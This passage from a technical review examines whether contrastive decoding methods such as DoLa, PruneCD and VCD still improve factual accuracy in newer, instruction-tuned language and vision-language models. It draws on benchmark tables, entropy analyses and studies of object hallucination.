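| StrategyQA | 75.4 → 73.4 | 67.0 → 68.5 | 59.2 → 60.4 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 → 78.2 | 66.0 → 66.4 | 35.9 → 36.4 |

The large MC2 gain has turned into a small loss. Scores on TriviaQA, the most direct test of factual recall here, barely change at any model size. The 8B model's one-point gain on GSM8K is 13 problems out of 1,319, about the size of the statistical error.

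In open-ended answers, the pattern seen with LLaMA-33B appears again, more strongly. The prompt includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With DoLa, the 8B model gave informative answers much more often, but the share of false answers nearly doubled, from 11% to 21%. Yu and colleagues multiply truthfulness by informativeness, and that score rose from 37 to 53, though the result is a failure if the goal is fewer false statements.

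*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) found no such rise. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave true and informative answers 60% of the time with the best of seven DoLa settings and 61% with greedy decoding. The difference is two questions, and Sun had to rewrite the method because the original code doesn't run on Llama 3. The result may differ from Yu and colleagues' because Sun's model started with fewer refusals for DoLa to turn into answers. In a sample of 100 questions, it was already informative 69% of the time under greedy decoding.

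Neither comparison isolates the effect of a new model generation, because the first LLaMA models were base models and these are instruction-tuned. Tests of DoLa on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 come closer (see the next section).

### What happens when the early layer is uniform

Yu and colleagues attribute DoLa's weak results to early-layer predictions that contain almost no information. They measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's predictions on 1,000 TriviaQA prompts. The full model averaged 1.37 nats, equivalent to a choice among about four equally likely tokens. The early layer averaged 11.75 nats, close to the maximum of 11.76, at which all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would be equally likely. On average, fewer than one of the early layer's top 25 tokens was also in the final layer's top 25.

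Subtracting a uniform distribution achieves nothing. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the early layer gives each a probability of 1/V, and DoLa's score for token *i* becomes

ln p_i − ln(1/V) = ln p_i + ln V

Every token's score rises by the same 11.76, so the tokens keep the final layer's ranking. Converting the scores into probabilities cancels the constant, which leaves the final layer's probabilities, rescaled over the tokens that pass the plausibility constraint.

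The measured predictions were not perfectly uniform. Judging by the gap between 11.75 and 11.76, a typical token's early probability was within about 15% of the uniform value, though individual tokens may have deviated further. A contrast that small can do little more than reverse a near-tie between two tokens.

Other parts of the procedure can still change the output. The plausibility constraint affects sampling but not greedy decoding, while the repetition penalty affects both. In its usual form, the penalty divides a positive score by 1.2, so its effect depends on how large the scores are, and the added constant makes them large. If a token that has already appeared has a probability of 80% and a new one has 12%, their scores after the subtraction are 11.54 and 9.64. The penalty reduces the first to 9.61, so greedy decoding picks the new token.

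This may be why DoLa makes models refuse less. Common software applies the penalty to words in the prompt as well as to the model's own output, and the prompt contains the phrase "I have no comment". Yu and colleagues used the standard software and a penalty of 1.2, but they didn't test this explanation. Multiple-choice scoring doesn't use a repetition penalty, but skipping the conversion back into probabilities adds 11.76 to an answer's total for each token, which favours longer answers.

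He, Takase and colleagues (2025) report results in *DeLTa* that can be used to check the derivation. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.9 and included a version with the plausibility constraint but no contrast. If the early layer is uniform, DoLa should do about as well as the constraint alone. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Plain sampling | Constraint only | DoLa, lower half | DoLa, upper half |
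|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.8 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 45.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.0 | 35.8 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.7 | 81.6 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

The prediction holds for Llama-3.1-8B. DoLa seems to add about three points to plain sampling, but the constraint alone, which discards unlikely tokens, adds five. DoLa's main score was also within two points of the constraint's on the other four benchmarks. A researcher who compared DoLa only with plain sampling would have credited the contrast between layers with a gain that came from the constraint.

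Subtracting a uniform distribution could not have lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14 points, so the drop has another cause. The model's upper layers must make predictions that are far from uniform but unhelpful, and the contrast then shifts the output in the wrong direction.

Flat predictions also cause DoLa's method of choosing a layer to fail. Yu and colleagues found that, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method always chose the lowest available layer, which was layer 16 when the candidates were the upper half of the stack and layer 0 when they were the lower half. In the examples they examined, it did so for both names and ordinary words, without the variation that Chuang and colleagues saw in LLaMA-7B. A later method, in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), chooses the layer using the model's attention patterns (how strongly each token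 draws on earlier ones) instead of the divergence, but a better choice can help only if some early layer is informative.

### Early layers across model generations

No one seems to have published the same entropy measurement for the first LLaMA models, so it is unclear whether flat early layers are new. The nearest evidence comes from work on early exit, which saves time by stopping at an early layer if it already predicts what the final layer will. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) scores models on how well they suit this method. For each layer, it combines the share of the stack that stopping there would skip with the similarity between that layer's output and the final layer's. It then averages the results over layers to get a score between 0 and 1.

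| Family | Scores, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 2 7B 0.52; Llama 3 8B 0.46; Llama 3.1 8B 0.46; Llama 4 Scout 0.47 |
| Qwen | Qwen2 7B 0.36; Qwen2.5 7B 0.41; Qwen3 8B 0.51 |
| OpenAI, open-weight | GPT-OSS-20B 0.59 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that early layers are becoming less like the final one. The Llama scores support this from Llama 2 to Llama 3, the step that matters most for DoLa's record. But the Qwen scores rise with each generation, and GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models, has the highest score. GPT-OSS-20B activates only some of its parameters for each token, so its score also conflicts with their finding that such models have less informative early layers.

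A second test shows the difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3 more clearly. Wei and colleagues gave the program the final prediction in advance and had it stop at the first layer whose output was similar enough, provided that accuracy fell by no more than about five points. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 2 could skip 4.7% of its layers, Llama 3 0.18% and GPT-OSS-20B 7.3%. Qwen3-8B could skip only 0.1% despite its high score, so the score is only a rough guide.

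Across published copies of Pythia-12B saved throughout pretraining, the middle layers grew less similar to the final layer. Instruction tuning also reduced this similarity in Qwen3-4B. But within the Qwen3 and Llama families, similarity was mostly higher in larger models, especially those above 20 billion parameters.

The score doesn't measure how well DoLa would work, and Wei and colleagues didn't run DoLa. The method needs an early layer that makes sensible predictions but lacks some of the information the final layer has. A layer nearly identical to the final one would be as useless as one with uniform predictions. But if uninformative early layers limit DoLa, it has the best chance of improving again in large models. The Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 results above can't rule this out, because they all come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

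The Qwen scores are also consistent with DoLa's harmful effect on Qwen2.5-7B. Wei and colleagues found that in its predecessor, Qwen2-7B, the logits of most layers had little similarity to the final logits, and the similarity was sometimes negative. Subtracting such a layer's prediction adds large differences that have little to do with facts.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, raise a more basic problem. They studied confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model gives an average token probability of at least 95%, in five model families between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Such errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the instruction-tuned models as in the base versions. Reading predictions layer by layer, they found that the model settled on its confident answers only in the last 15% of its layers, whether those answers were right or wrong. DoLa relies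 on the assumption that what emerges late is knowledge. If confident mistakes emerge just as late, subtracting an early layer amplifies them too.

Huang and colleagues also tried five training-free fixes, including DoLa, and required each to preserve at least 97% of correct answers. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors. DoLa's plausibility constraint largely prevents it from correcting these errors, because when the model is 95% confident in a token, the constraint rules out all the others. At best, DoLa can correct errors the model was unsure about.

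### Successors to DoLa

Several teams have kept the idea of contrasting a model with itself and changed the source of the weaker prediction.

PruneCD, Yu and colleagues' own method, removes between one and eight layers from the middle of the model and runs the rest through to the output. It chooses them by removing one layer at a time and finding which removals most harm the model's answers to TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. The reduced copy's predictions are worse than the full model's but far from uniform, with an average entropy of 2.27. On average, 15.5 of its top 25 tokens were also in the full model's top 25.

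PruneCD raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.2 points on the 1B model, 4.6 on the 3B and 4.3 on the 8B. These gains are 5%, 13% and 19% of the headroom, so by this measure the gain grows with size within this range, much as O'Brien and Lewis found with a separate amateur model. The gain remained when Yu and colleagues used the same settings for every task. On TriviaQA, the gain was about one point or less at every size, so the method helps arithmetic reasoning more than recall. The 8B model's combined TruthfulQA score rose from 37 to 79, partly because of how the answers were scored. The model often wrote "I have no comment" followed by a short reason, and the judges counted such replies as both true and informative.

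*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps every layer but alters attention to create two weakened versions of the model. One ignores punctuation in the early layers, the other ignores content words in the middle layers, and the method averages the two contrasts. On Llama 3 8B, MC1 rose by 5.5 points and StrategyQA by 2.8, compared with 3.5 and 1.5 on Llama 2 7B. The gains therefore persisted from Llama 2 to Llama 3, while DoLa's MC2 gain disappeared.

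SLED (self-logits evolution decoding) treats the difference between early and final logits as a hint about what the model knows, and moves the final logits a small step in that direction. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) describes this step as an approximate form of the gradient updates used in training, though SLED changes the logits, not the weights. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, SLED raised MC1 by 0.5 to 1.3 points on three Llama models, changed StrategyQA by less than a point, and lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, by 6.6 to 7.9 points. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reports that its team needed the inventors' help to update SLED for recent models, and had to search for new settings for each one.

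DeLTa, He and colleagues' method, fits a straight line to each token's logits over the last few layers and uses the line's value at the final layer or half a layer beyond it. Going beyond the final layer extrapolates over depth, much as the method Chang and colleagues described extrapolates over model size. DeLTa beat the plausibility constraint alone on StrategyQA for all three models, by 2.8 to 6.1 points. But in five of the 15 combinations of model and task, the settings that did best on validation questions fitted the line to only the last two layers and read it at the final one. A line through two points passes through both, so this returns the final layer's original logits. In all five cases, DeLTa scored the same as the constraint alone, including 81.6% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B. DeLTa also made Llama-3.1-8B about five times slower.

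| Method | Source of the weaker prediction | Largest model tested | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PruneCD | Copy with some layers removed | 8B | Llama 3.2 |
| LayerCake | Copy with some attention blocked | 13B | Llama 3 |
| SLED, as tested by Wu and colleagues | Earlier layers | 13B | Llama 3 |
| DeLTa | Trend over the last layers | 8B | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 |

None of these tests includes a reasoning model or a model released after 2024, and He and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test larger models. PruneCD and LayerCake seem more likely than DoLa to still help, because their weaker prediction comes from a damaged but complete run of the model and doesn't depend on what an early layer contains. However, the results supporting them come from the researchers who developed them.

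Much of the evidence against DoLa comes from teams promoting a rival method, so it may also be biased. Wu and colleagues report that DoLa cut Llama 2 13B's score on the expert portion of FACTOR from 67.8% to 44.9%, whereas Chuang and colleagues found gains on other portions of FACTOR with every first-generation LLaMA model. A loss that large suggests an unsuitable choice of layers. Sun searched over seven settings and still found no gain, so that result is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

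There is little evidence on reasoning models. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) tested DoLa and three other decoding methods, one of them its own, on QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model from the makers of Qwen. None of the four increased the share of problems that at least one of 16 sampled solutions gets right. Entropy changed with depth in a similar way in most of the reasoning models in the study, but in QwQ-32B it fell sharply in the early layers, then rose a little and fluctuated before settling near the last layer. The paper suggests that DoLa fails because of this instability, since it relies on knowledge building up steadily from layer to layer.

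## Is it size or post-training that shrinks the gain from decoding?

The Llama 3 models on which DoLa stopped helping were both newer than the first LLaMA models and instruction-tuned, so either change could be responsible. Shi and colleagues separated the effects of size and post-training by comparing 14 decoding methods on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their results suggest that post-training, rather than size alone, shrinks the gain.

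### Fourteen methods on six models

Eight of the methods are deterministic, including greedy decoding, contrastive decoding and DoLa, and the other six use sampling. Shi and colleagues tested all of them on the 7B models, on tasks ranging from translation to writing code. They tested the larger models on only three of these tasks: GSM8K, short programming problems (MBPP) and continuing news articles. Their amateur model for contrastive decoding was TinyLlama, a base model with 1.1 billion parameters.

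They report each method at its best setting for each dataset, choosing from five strengths for contrastive decoding (β from 0.1 to 0.9) and two layer ranges for DoLa. Greedy decoding has no settings to tune, so this slightly favours the other methods. The table shows GSM8K accuracy, with the change from greedy decoding in brackets.

| Model | Greedy | Contrastive decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
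| 7B base | 13.9 | 17.2 (+3.3) | 15.4 (+1.5) |
| 13B base | 28.8 | 33.4 (+4.6) | 28.6 (−0.2) |
| 70B base | 57.4 | 63.9 (+6.5) | 61.3 (+3.9) |
| 7B chat | 24.8 | 26.5 (+1.7) | 22.1 (−2.7) |
| 13B chat | 34.6 | 36.6 (+2.1) | 33.1 (−1.4) |
| 70B chat | 51.9 | 52.2 (+0.3) | 48.8 (−3.1) |

In the base models, the gain from contrastive decoding grew with size, from 4% of the headroom at 7B to 15% at 70B. In the chat models, it was small at 7B and 13B and close to zero at 70B (four problems out of 1,319). The 70B chat model started with lower accuracy than the 70B base model, so a lack of errors to correct can't explain its smaller gain. At 70B, the base model did best with the strongest contrast tested (β = 0.9) and the chat model with the weakest (β = 0.1). DoLa lowered accuracy in the chat models at all three sizes.

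The base and chat models differed in their prompts as well as their training, since the base models' prompts included eight worked examples before each question and the chat models' included none. Also, TinyLlama had no post-training, so contrasting it with a chat model amplifies the effects of post-training as well as those of size. The growing gain may also be specific to arithmetic, since on MBPP contrastive decoding changed the base models' scores by less than half a point at every size.

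An appendix gives some evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to Llama 2. It covers six more pairs of base and tuned models, including Llama 3 8B, but omits contrastive decoding and DoLa because it was hard to find suitable amateur models for the first and suitable layers for the second. It does include a variant of contrastive decoding that uses a simple table of word sequences already in the text as the amateur. This method raised the GSM8K scores of five of the six base models by between 1.4 and 4.0 points and lowered the sixth by 0.7. The results for the tuned versions ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 1.0. Llama 3 8B gained 4.0 points as a base model and lost 1.0 after tuning.

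### DoLa's effect on factual accuracy

DoLa caused its largest drop on a test of factual accuracy, the kind of task it was designed for. The test, FActScore, measures the percentage of individual statements that are correct in short biographies written by a model. The 7B chat model scored 44.74 with greedy decoding, 36.37 with DoLa and 46.11 with contrastive decoding.

Shi and colleagues read DoLa's outputs and found that the chat model often failed to stop. In one example it finished a news item, offered to make changes, and then kept writing "To Complete the Text...". They don't say how much of the FActScore loss this caused, but other results fit this explanation. DoLa lowered the score from 16.4 to 8.8 on one-sentence summaries, where extra text hurts the score, but gained two points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. A better stopping rule might therefore undo some of the harm,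 but it wouldn't produce the factual gain DoLa was meant to provide.

Decoding methods can also affect how well a model's probabilities indicate its errors. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) measured how well an answer's probability separates good answers from bad ones, on a scale where 100 matches a perfect ranking. For Llama 2 7B chat on TriviaQA, the score was 63 with greedy decoding, 61 with DoLa and 16 with contrastive decoding. On German-to-English translation, contrastive decoding improved the score. Anyone who relies on probabilities to flag doubtful facts would need to check that they still work after adding a contrastive method.

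### How much depends on tuning

Finding the best setting for every dataset is impractical when users may ask anything, so Shi and colleagues also tested each method with a single setting for all tasks. They expressed each score as a percentage of the best score any method achieved on that dataset, then averaged the percentages.

| Method | 7B base, tuned | 7B base, one setting | 7B chat, tuned | 7B chat, one setting |
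|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Contrastive decoding | 92.9 | 83.5 | 92.8 | 89.4 |
| DoLa | 89.9 | 86.3 | 75.0 | 73.3 |

Using one setting cut contrastive decoding's lead over greedy decoding from 14 points to 5 on the base model and from about 5 to 1.5 on the chat model. Even the 14-point lead is weak evidence of better accuracy, because about 12 of those points came from three open-ended writing tasks, on which greedy decoding repeats itself and scores very badly. DoLa trailed greedy decoding by 13 points on the chat model even after tuning, so a poor choice between the two layer ranges doesn't explain the gap.

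The best settings also changed with model size, and Shi and colleagues advise against reusing a small model's settings on a large one. Retuning adds work to methods that already need a second model.

### Does scale make decoding matter less?

Shi and colleagues also conclude that larger models depend less on the choice of decoding method. They base this on the standard deviation of the 14 scores divided by their mean, which falls with size in both base and chat models. But on GSM8K the mean for base models quadruples between 7B and 70B, so this ratio doesn't show how the spread itself changes. Recomputing the figures from their published scores gives a different result.

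| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation ÷ mean | Deviation without top-k and Mirostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 14.1 | 3.3 | 23% | 2.5 |
| 13B base | 27.3 | 5.1 | 19% | 3.0 |
| 70B base | 56.6 | 6.8 | 12% | 2.5 |
| 7B chat | 25.1 | 1.6 | 6% | 1.6 |
| 13B chat | 36.2 | 1.5 | 4% | 1.6 |
| 70B chat | 52.1 | 1.2 | 2% | 1.2 |

The spread among base models doubled in points, but two sampling methods account for the whole increase, so good decoding didn't become twice as valuable. Top-k sampling chooses at random among a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and Mirostat tries to keep the text at a set level of unpredictability. Both can add randomness even when one token is much more probable than the rest. They scored 5 and 6 points below greedy decoding at 7B, and 13 and 19 points below it at 70B, where the stronger model has more correct solutions that randomness can spoil.

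Without these two methods, the spread in the base models is about the same at 7B and 70B. The chat models have a much smaller spread at every size, and it narrows a little further at 70B. Post-training therefore has a far larger effect than size on how much the choice of method matters.

### Why a confident model leaves a decoder little to change

The likely reason is that post-training concentrates probability on fewer tokens. On GSM8K, Shi and colleagues measured an average entropy of 1.05 for the 7B base model and 0.27 for the chat model. If the unit is nats, as in the earlier measurements of DoLa's layers, these values are equivalent to choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens in the base model and 1.3 in the chat model.

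In a made-up example with roughly these entropies, the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 48%, 30% and 22%, while the chat model gives two tokens 92% and 8%. The usual plausibility constraint removes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. All three of the base model's tokens pass, but the chat model's second token falls below the 9.2% cut-off, so contrastive decoding on the chat model has to choose the same token as greedy decoding.

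Removing the constraint would not help much. At β = 0.5, the second token scores higher only if its ratio of expert to amateur probability is more than (p₁/p₂)² times the first token's. That factor is (48/30)², or about 2.6, for the base model and (92/8)², or about 132, for the chat model.

A chat model with high average confidence may still have low confidence at a few tokens that determine the answer. A contrast could help at those tokens, which is why Tang and colleagues' method intervenes only when confidence drops.

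Shi and colleagues report entropy only for the 7B models, so their measurements can't show how size affects it. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared the effects of size and post-training in Llama 2 and Llama 3. They measured what they call the branching factor, the exponential of average entropy, which gives the effective number of choices at each step. Post-training typically reduced it by a factor of two to five, and had a larger effect than model size, model generation and the amount of information in the prompt. In the 7B version of OLMo 2, an open model family with published intermediate checkpoints, most of the drop came from learning to imitate example answers, while in the 13B version more of it came from the later stage of training on preferences.

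Yang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy models lose on MMLU's science and mathematics questions when sampling becomes more random. In the table, "usual" means sampling at a temperature of 0.6 from only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. "Random" means sampling at a temperature of 1 from all tokens.

| Model | Usual | Random | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
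| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0 | 37.0 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 63.0 | 50.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0 | 63.5 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 78.5 | 75.9 | 2.6 |
| 8B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3 | 59.7 | 6.6 |

Size alone reduced the loss only from 17.0 to 14.5 points, and post-training alone from 17.0 to 12.5. Together they reduced it to 2.6. This resembles the Llama 2 result, in which the benefit of contrastive decoding disappeared only in the largest chat model. The 8B instruction-tuned model still lost a fifth of its accuracy, which qualifies Yang and colleagues' own statement that tuned models typically vary by less than 10%.

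Low entropy is only part of the explanation. At the usual setting, the 8B reasoning model had a lower branching factor than the tuned 70B model (1.23 against 1.28) but lost more accuracy. Some decoding methods also kept working on Llama 2's chat models. Beam search, which develops several partial answers in parallel and keeps the most probable, gained 4.0 points on GSM8K at 7B and 5.2 at 13B, though it lost 1.1 at 70B. A vote over 20 sampled answers beat greedy decoding by 8.0 points on the 7B base model and 12.1 on the 7B chat model. Post-training mainly weakened the methods that work by choosing a token other than the model's most probable one.

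### Reasoning models and the problem of loops

If confidence determines how sensitive a model is to decoding, reasoning models should be even less sensitive. Yang and colleagues found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had lower branching factors than ordinary tuned models, even for outputs of the same length. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by up to 15% across nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Higher temperatures generally gave better peak scores.

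Chance accounts for some of that variation. One of the three benchmarks, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, and the same model's scores on it vary widely between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs per setting on this benchmark, but for a model that solves 30% of the problems, that average can still have a standard error of about 2.6 points. Across eleven temperatures, chance alone is likely to produce a spread of several points. It is less likely to explain the general improvement at higher temperatures.

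Loops may explain why the gain from decoding shrinks. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on AIME problems and counted an answer as looping if it repeated the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its answers, and the 32B version looped in 37%.

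Pipis and colleagues trace one kind of loop to steps that a model finds hard to learn. Suppose the training examples make progress 70% of the time and repeat an earlier remark 30% of the time. If the model can't tell which of five possible steps is right, it splits the 70% evenly among them, giving each 14%. Repeating the remark is then the most probable action, at 30%, so greedy decoding always chooses it. Sampling gives the model a chance to escape the loop but doesn't teach it the right step, and the researchers call temperature a stopgap.

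Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). In *p-less Sampling* (2025), most sampling methods did much worse on a 7B reasoning model at higher temperatures, in tests up to 2. Compression can also make temperature matter in a larger model. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, with its weights compressed to two bits each, improved from 60.6% with greedy decoding to 65.0% at a temperature of 0.6, and the share of looping answers fell from 29% to 18%.

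These studies varied ordinary sampling settings and did not test contrastive decoding or DoLa. But they show that greedy decoding, which most of the older work used as its baseline, is a poor baseline for reasoning models. A fix that only interrupts repetition, as DoLa's repetition penalty might, could seem to improve reasoning over greedy decoding. A fair test would compare the fix with sampling at the recommended temperature.

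### What commercial services allow

Outsiders can't use DoLa on commercial models because they can't see the intermediate layers, but contrastive decoding needs only the probabilities of the candidate tokens. OpenAI's interface can return log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position, which would often cover every token that passes the plausibility constraint. However, this option is mostly unavailable for reasoning models. A developer-forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message from most of the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." One user found that GPT-5.1 still provided them.

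Even temperature is becoming unavailable. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) repeatedly tested nine models that offer no temperature control. A user's table in another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when reasoning is off.

Anthropic removed these controls in stages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic told developers to set temperature or top-p (the limit on cumulative probability), but not both. Claude 5 Sonnet supports neither, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, ignores the settings instead of returning an error. A researcher who tests several temperatures through OpenRouter could therefore wrongly conclude that temperature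 doesn't affect the model's output.

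## Do the gains come from the mechanism claimed?

The mechanism behind a fix is the main reason to expect its gain to carry over to another model. If contrastive decoding works by subtracting a weaker predictor's faults, it should keep working as long as the weaker predictor has those faults. But if the gain comes from correcting a model's bias toward answering "No", the same fix may do nothing for a model without that bias, and may harm one biased toward "Yes". DoLa's results on Llama-3.1-8B are one example of a misattributed gain, since the plausibility constraint did better alone than with the contrast.

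Researchers have studied this problem most closely in models that answer questions about images. These models often mention objects that aren't in the picture, an error called object hallucination.

### Three ways to weaken the model's view

Three popular fixes for object hallucination run the model twice, once as the "expert" with its normal input and once as the "amateur", and combine the results with the contrastive decoding formula. The plausibility constraint is usually 0.1 and β is usually 1. With β at 1, the formula doubles the expert's logits and subtracts the amateur's. The methods differ in how they produce the amateur.

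Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds random noise to the image. With less detail, the model should rely more on which objects usually appear together, such as chairs around a table, and subtracting these predictions from the original ones should remove those guesses. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) puts a misleading instruction before the prompt and leaves the image unchanged. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps the original image and prompt, but after the early layers it discards the parts of the image that receive the most attention and continues with the least useful ones.

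Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and "Yes" is correct for half of them. CHAIR counts the objects that a model's captions mention but the images don't contain.

### Yes-or-no questions

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that VCD and SID mostly turn "No" answers into "Yes" answers. On one set of POPE questions, the open-weight model LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "Yes" only 39.2% of the time with greedy decoding. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, the model already answered "Yes" 54.0% of the time with greedy decoding. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

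When shown a noisy image, the amateur usually missed objects that were there, and answered "Yes" to only 28.2% of the first set. It seldom reported objects that weren't there, which is the error it is supposed to make. Subtracting its prediction, which leans towards "No", causes the shift towards "Yes".

To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues built two sham fixes. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes "No" to "Yes" whenever the two have similar probabilities. The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding. The adversarial questions ask about objects that are absent from the picture but often appear alongside those in it.

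| Model and questions | No fix | VCD | SID | Sham prompt | Sham rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, random | 87.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B, random | 86.7 | 89.2 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 90.0 |
| Qwen-VL-7B, random | 85.9 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, adversarial | 83.6 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 83.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B, adversarial | 84.3 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 83.9 |
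| Qwen-VL-7B, adversarial | 84.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 84.8 |

The sham rule beat VCD in every row, and the sham prompt beat SID in all but the first. However, the balance between "Yes" and "No" answers doesn't fully explain the changes in accuracy. On the adversarial questions, VCD brought the 13B model to 49.7% "Yes" answers, almost exactly the right share, but accuracy fell, so many of the new "Yes" answers must have been wrong.

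When the baseline is sampling, the plausibility constraint is another source of gains. When asked whether an image contained a cell phone, LLaVA-v1.5-7B assigned a probability of 91.2% to "No", the correct answer, and 8.8% to "Yes". Sampling would give the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The constraint removes "Yes" because its probability is just below the 9.12% cut-off, so the model always answers this question correctly.

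Across three models and three sets of questions, the constraint alone raised accuracy over plain sampling by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 for VCD, 1.2 for SID and 0.9 for ICD. The constraint can therefore account for all of the gain from SID and ICD but only about 70% of VCD's, less than the "nearly all" that Yin and colleagues claim. Greedy decoding with no fix did better. On the adversarial set, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 80.9% with greedy decoding, compared with 76.4% with VCD and sampling and 75.1% with plain sampling.

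### Looking for a correction inside the model

A shift towards "Yes" could still hide a real correction if the contrast pushed hallucinated answers towards "No". To check for this, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, ran LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions. Of its "Yes" answers, 3,453 were correct and about 260 were hallucinations. For each "Yes" answer, they computed the margin (the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No") with the normal input and with the weakened one. At β = 1, the contrast adds exactly the difference between these two margins.

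They then calculated the probability that the contrast pushes a randomly chosen hallucination further from "Yes" than it pushes a randomly chosen correct answer. This probability, called the AUC, is 0.5 if the contrast doesn't distinguish hallucinations from correct answers.

| Method | AUC | Average push on hallucinations | Average push on correct answers | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.0% |
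| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.0% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.9% |

VCD's AUC for separating hallucinations from correct answers is indistinguishable from chance, and VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "Yes". SID separates the two groups better, but only because it pushes hallucinations towards "Yes" less strongly than correct answers. ICD pushes hallucinations away from "Yes", but far too weakly. The median margin was 3.16, or odds of about 24 to 1 in favour of "Yes", and ICD's push of −0.17 lowers the odds only to about 20 to 1.

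Bendre and colleagues built an artificial push that suppresses hallucinations by design, to check that the test could have detected a real correction. This push got an AUC of about 0.89.

They also argue that SID's and ICD's better AUCs mean little, because whether an answer is a hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in the push. This argument is weak because only 7% of the "Yes" answers were hallucinations. With so few, whether an answer is a hallucination would explain little of the variation even if the push were fairly selective.

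A more persuasive control adds the same constant to every margin, using no information about any image. This raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, more than any of the three methods did. The constant was chosen on the test questions, which slightly inflates this result. But replacing each method's pushes with their average requires no such choice, and it still improved VCD from 85.0% to 86.5% and SID from 85.9% to 86.4%. For these two methods, varying the push from question to question lowered accuracy overall.

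The likely reason is that the weakened run still has much of the information about which objects are present. A simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states could tell by the eighth of 32 layers whether the object was in the image. Classifiers trained on the weakened runs also did fairly well. The subtraction cancels whatever the two runs share, which is almost everything with ICD because both runs receive the same intact image.

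### Captions and random noise

Captions are a better test than yes-or-no questions because a general push towards "Yes" can't improve the results. Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 images. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image, so lower is better.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
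| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

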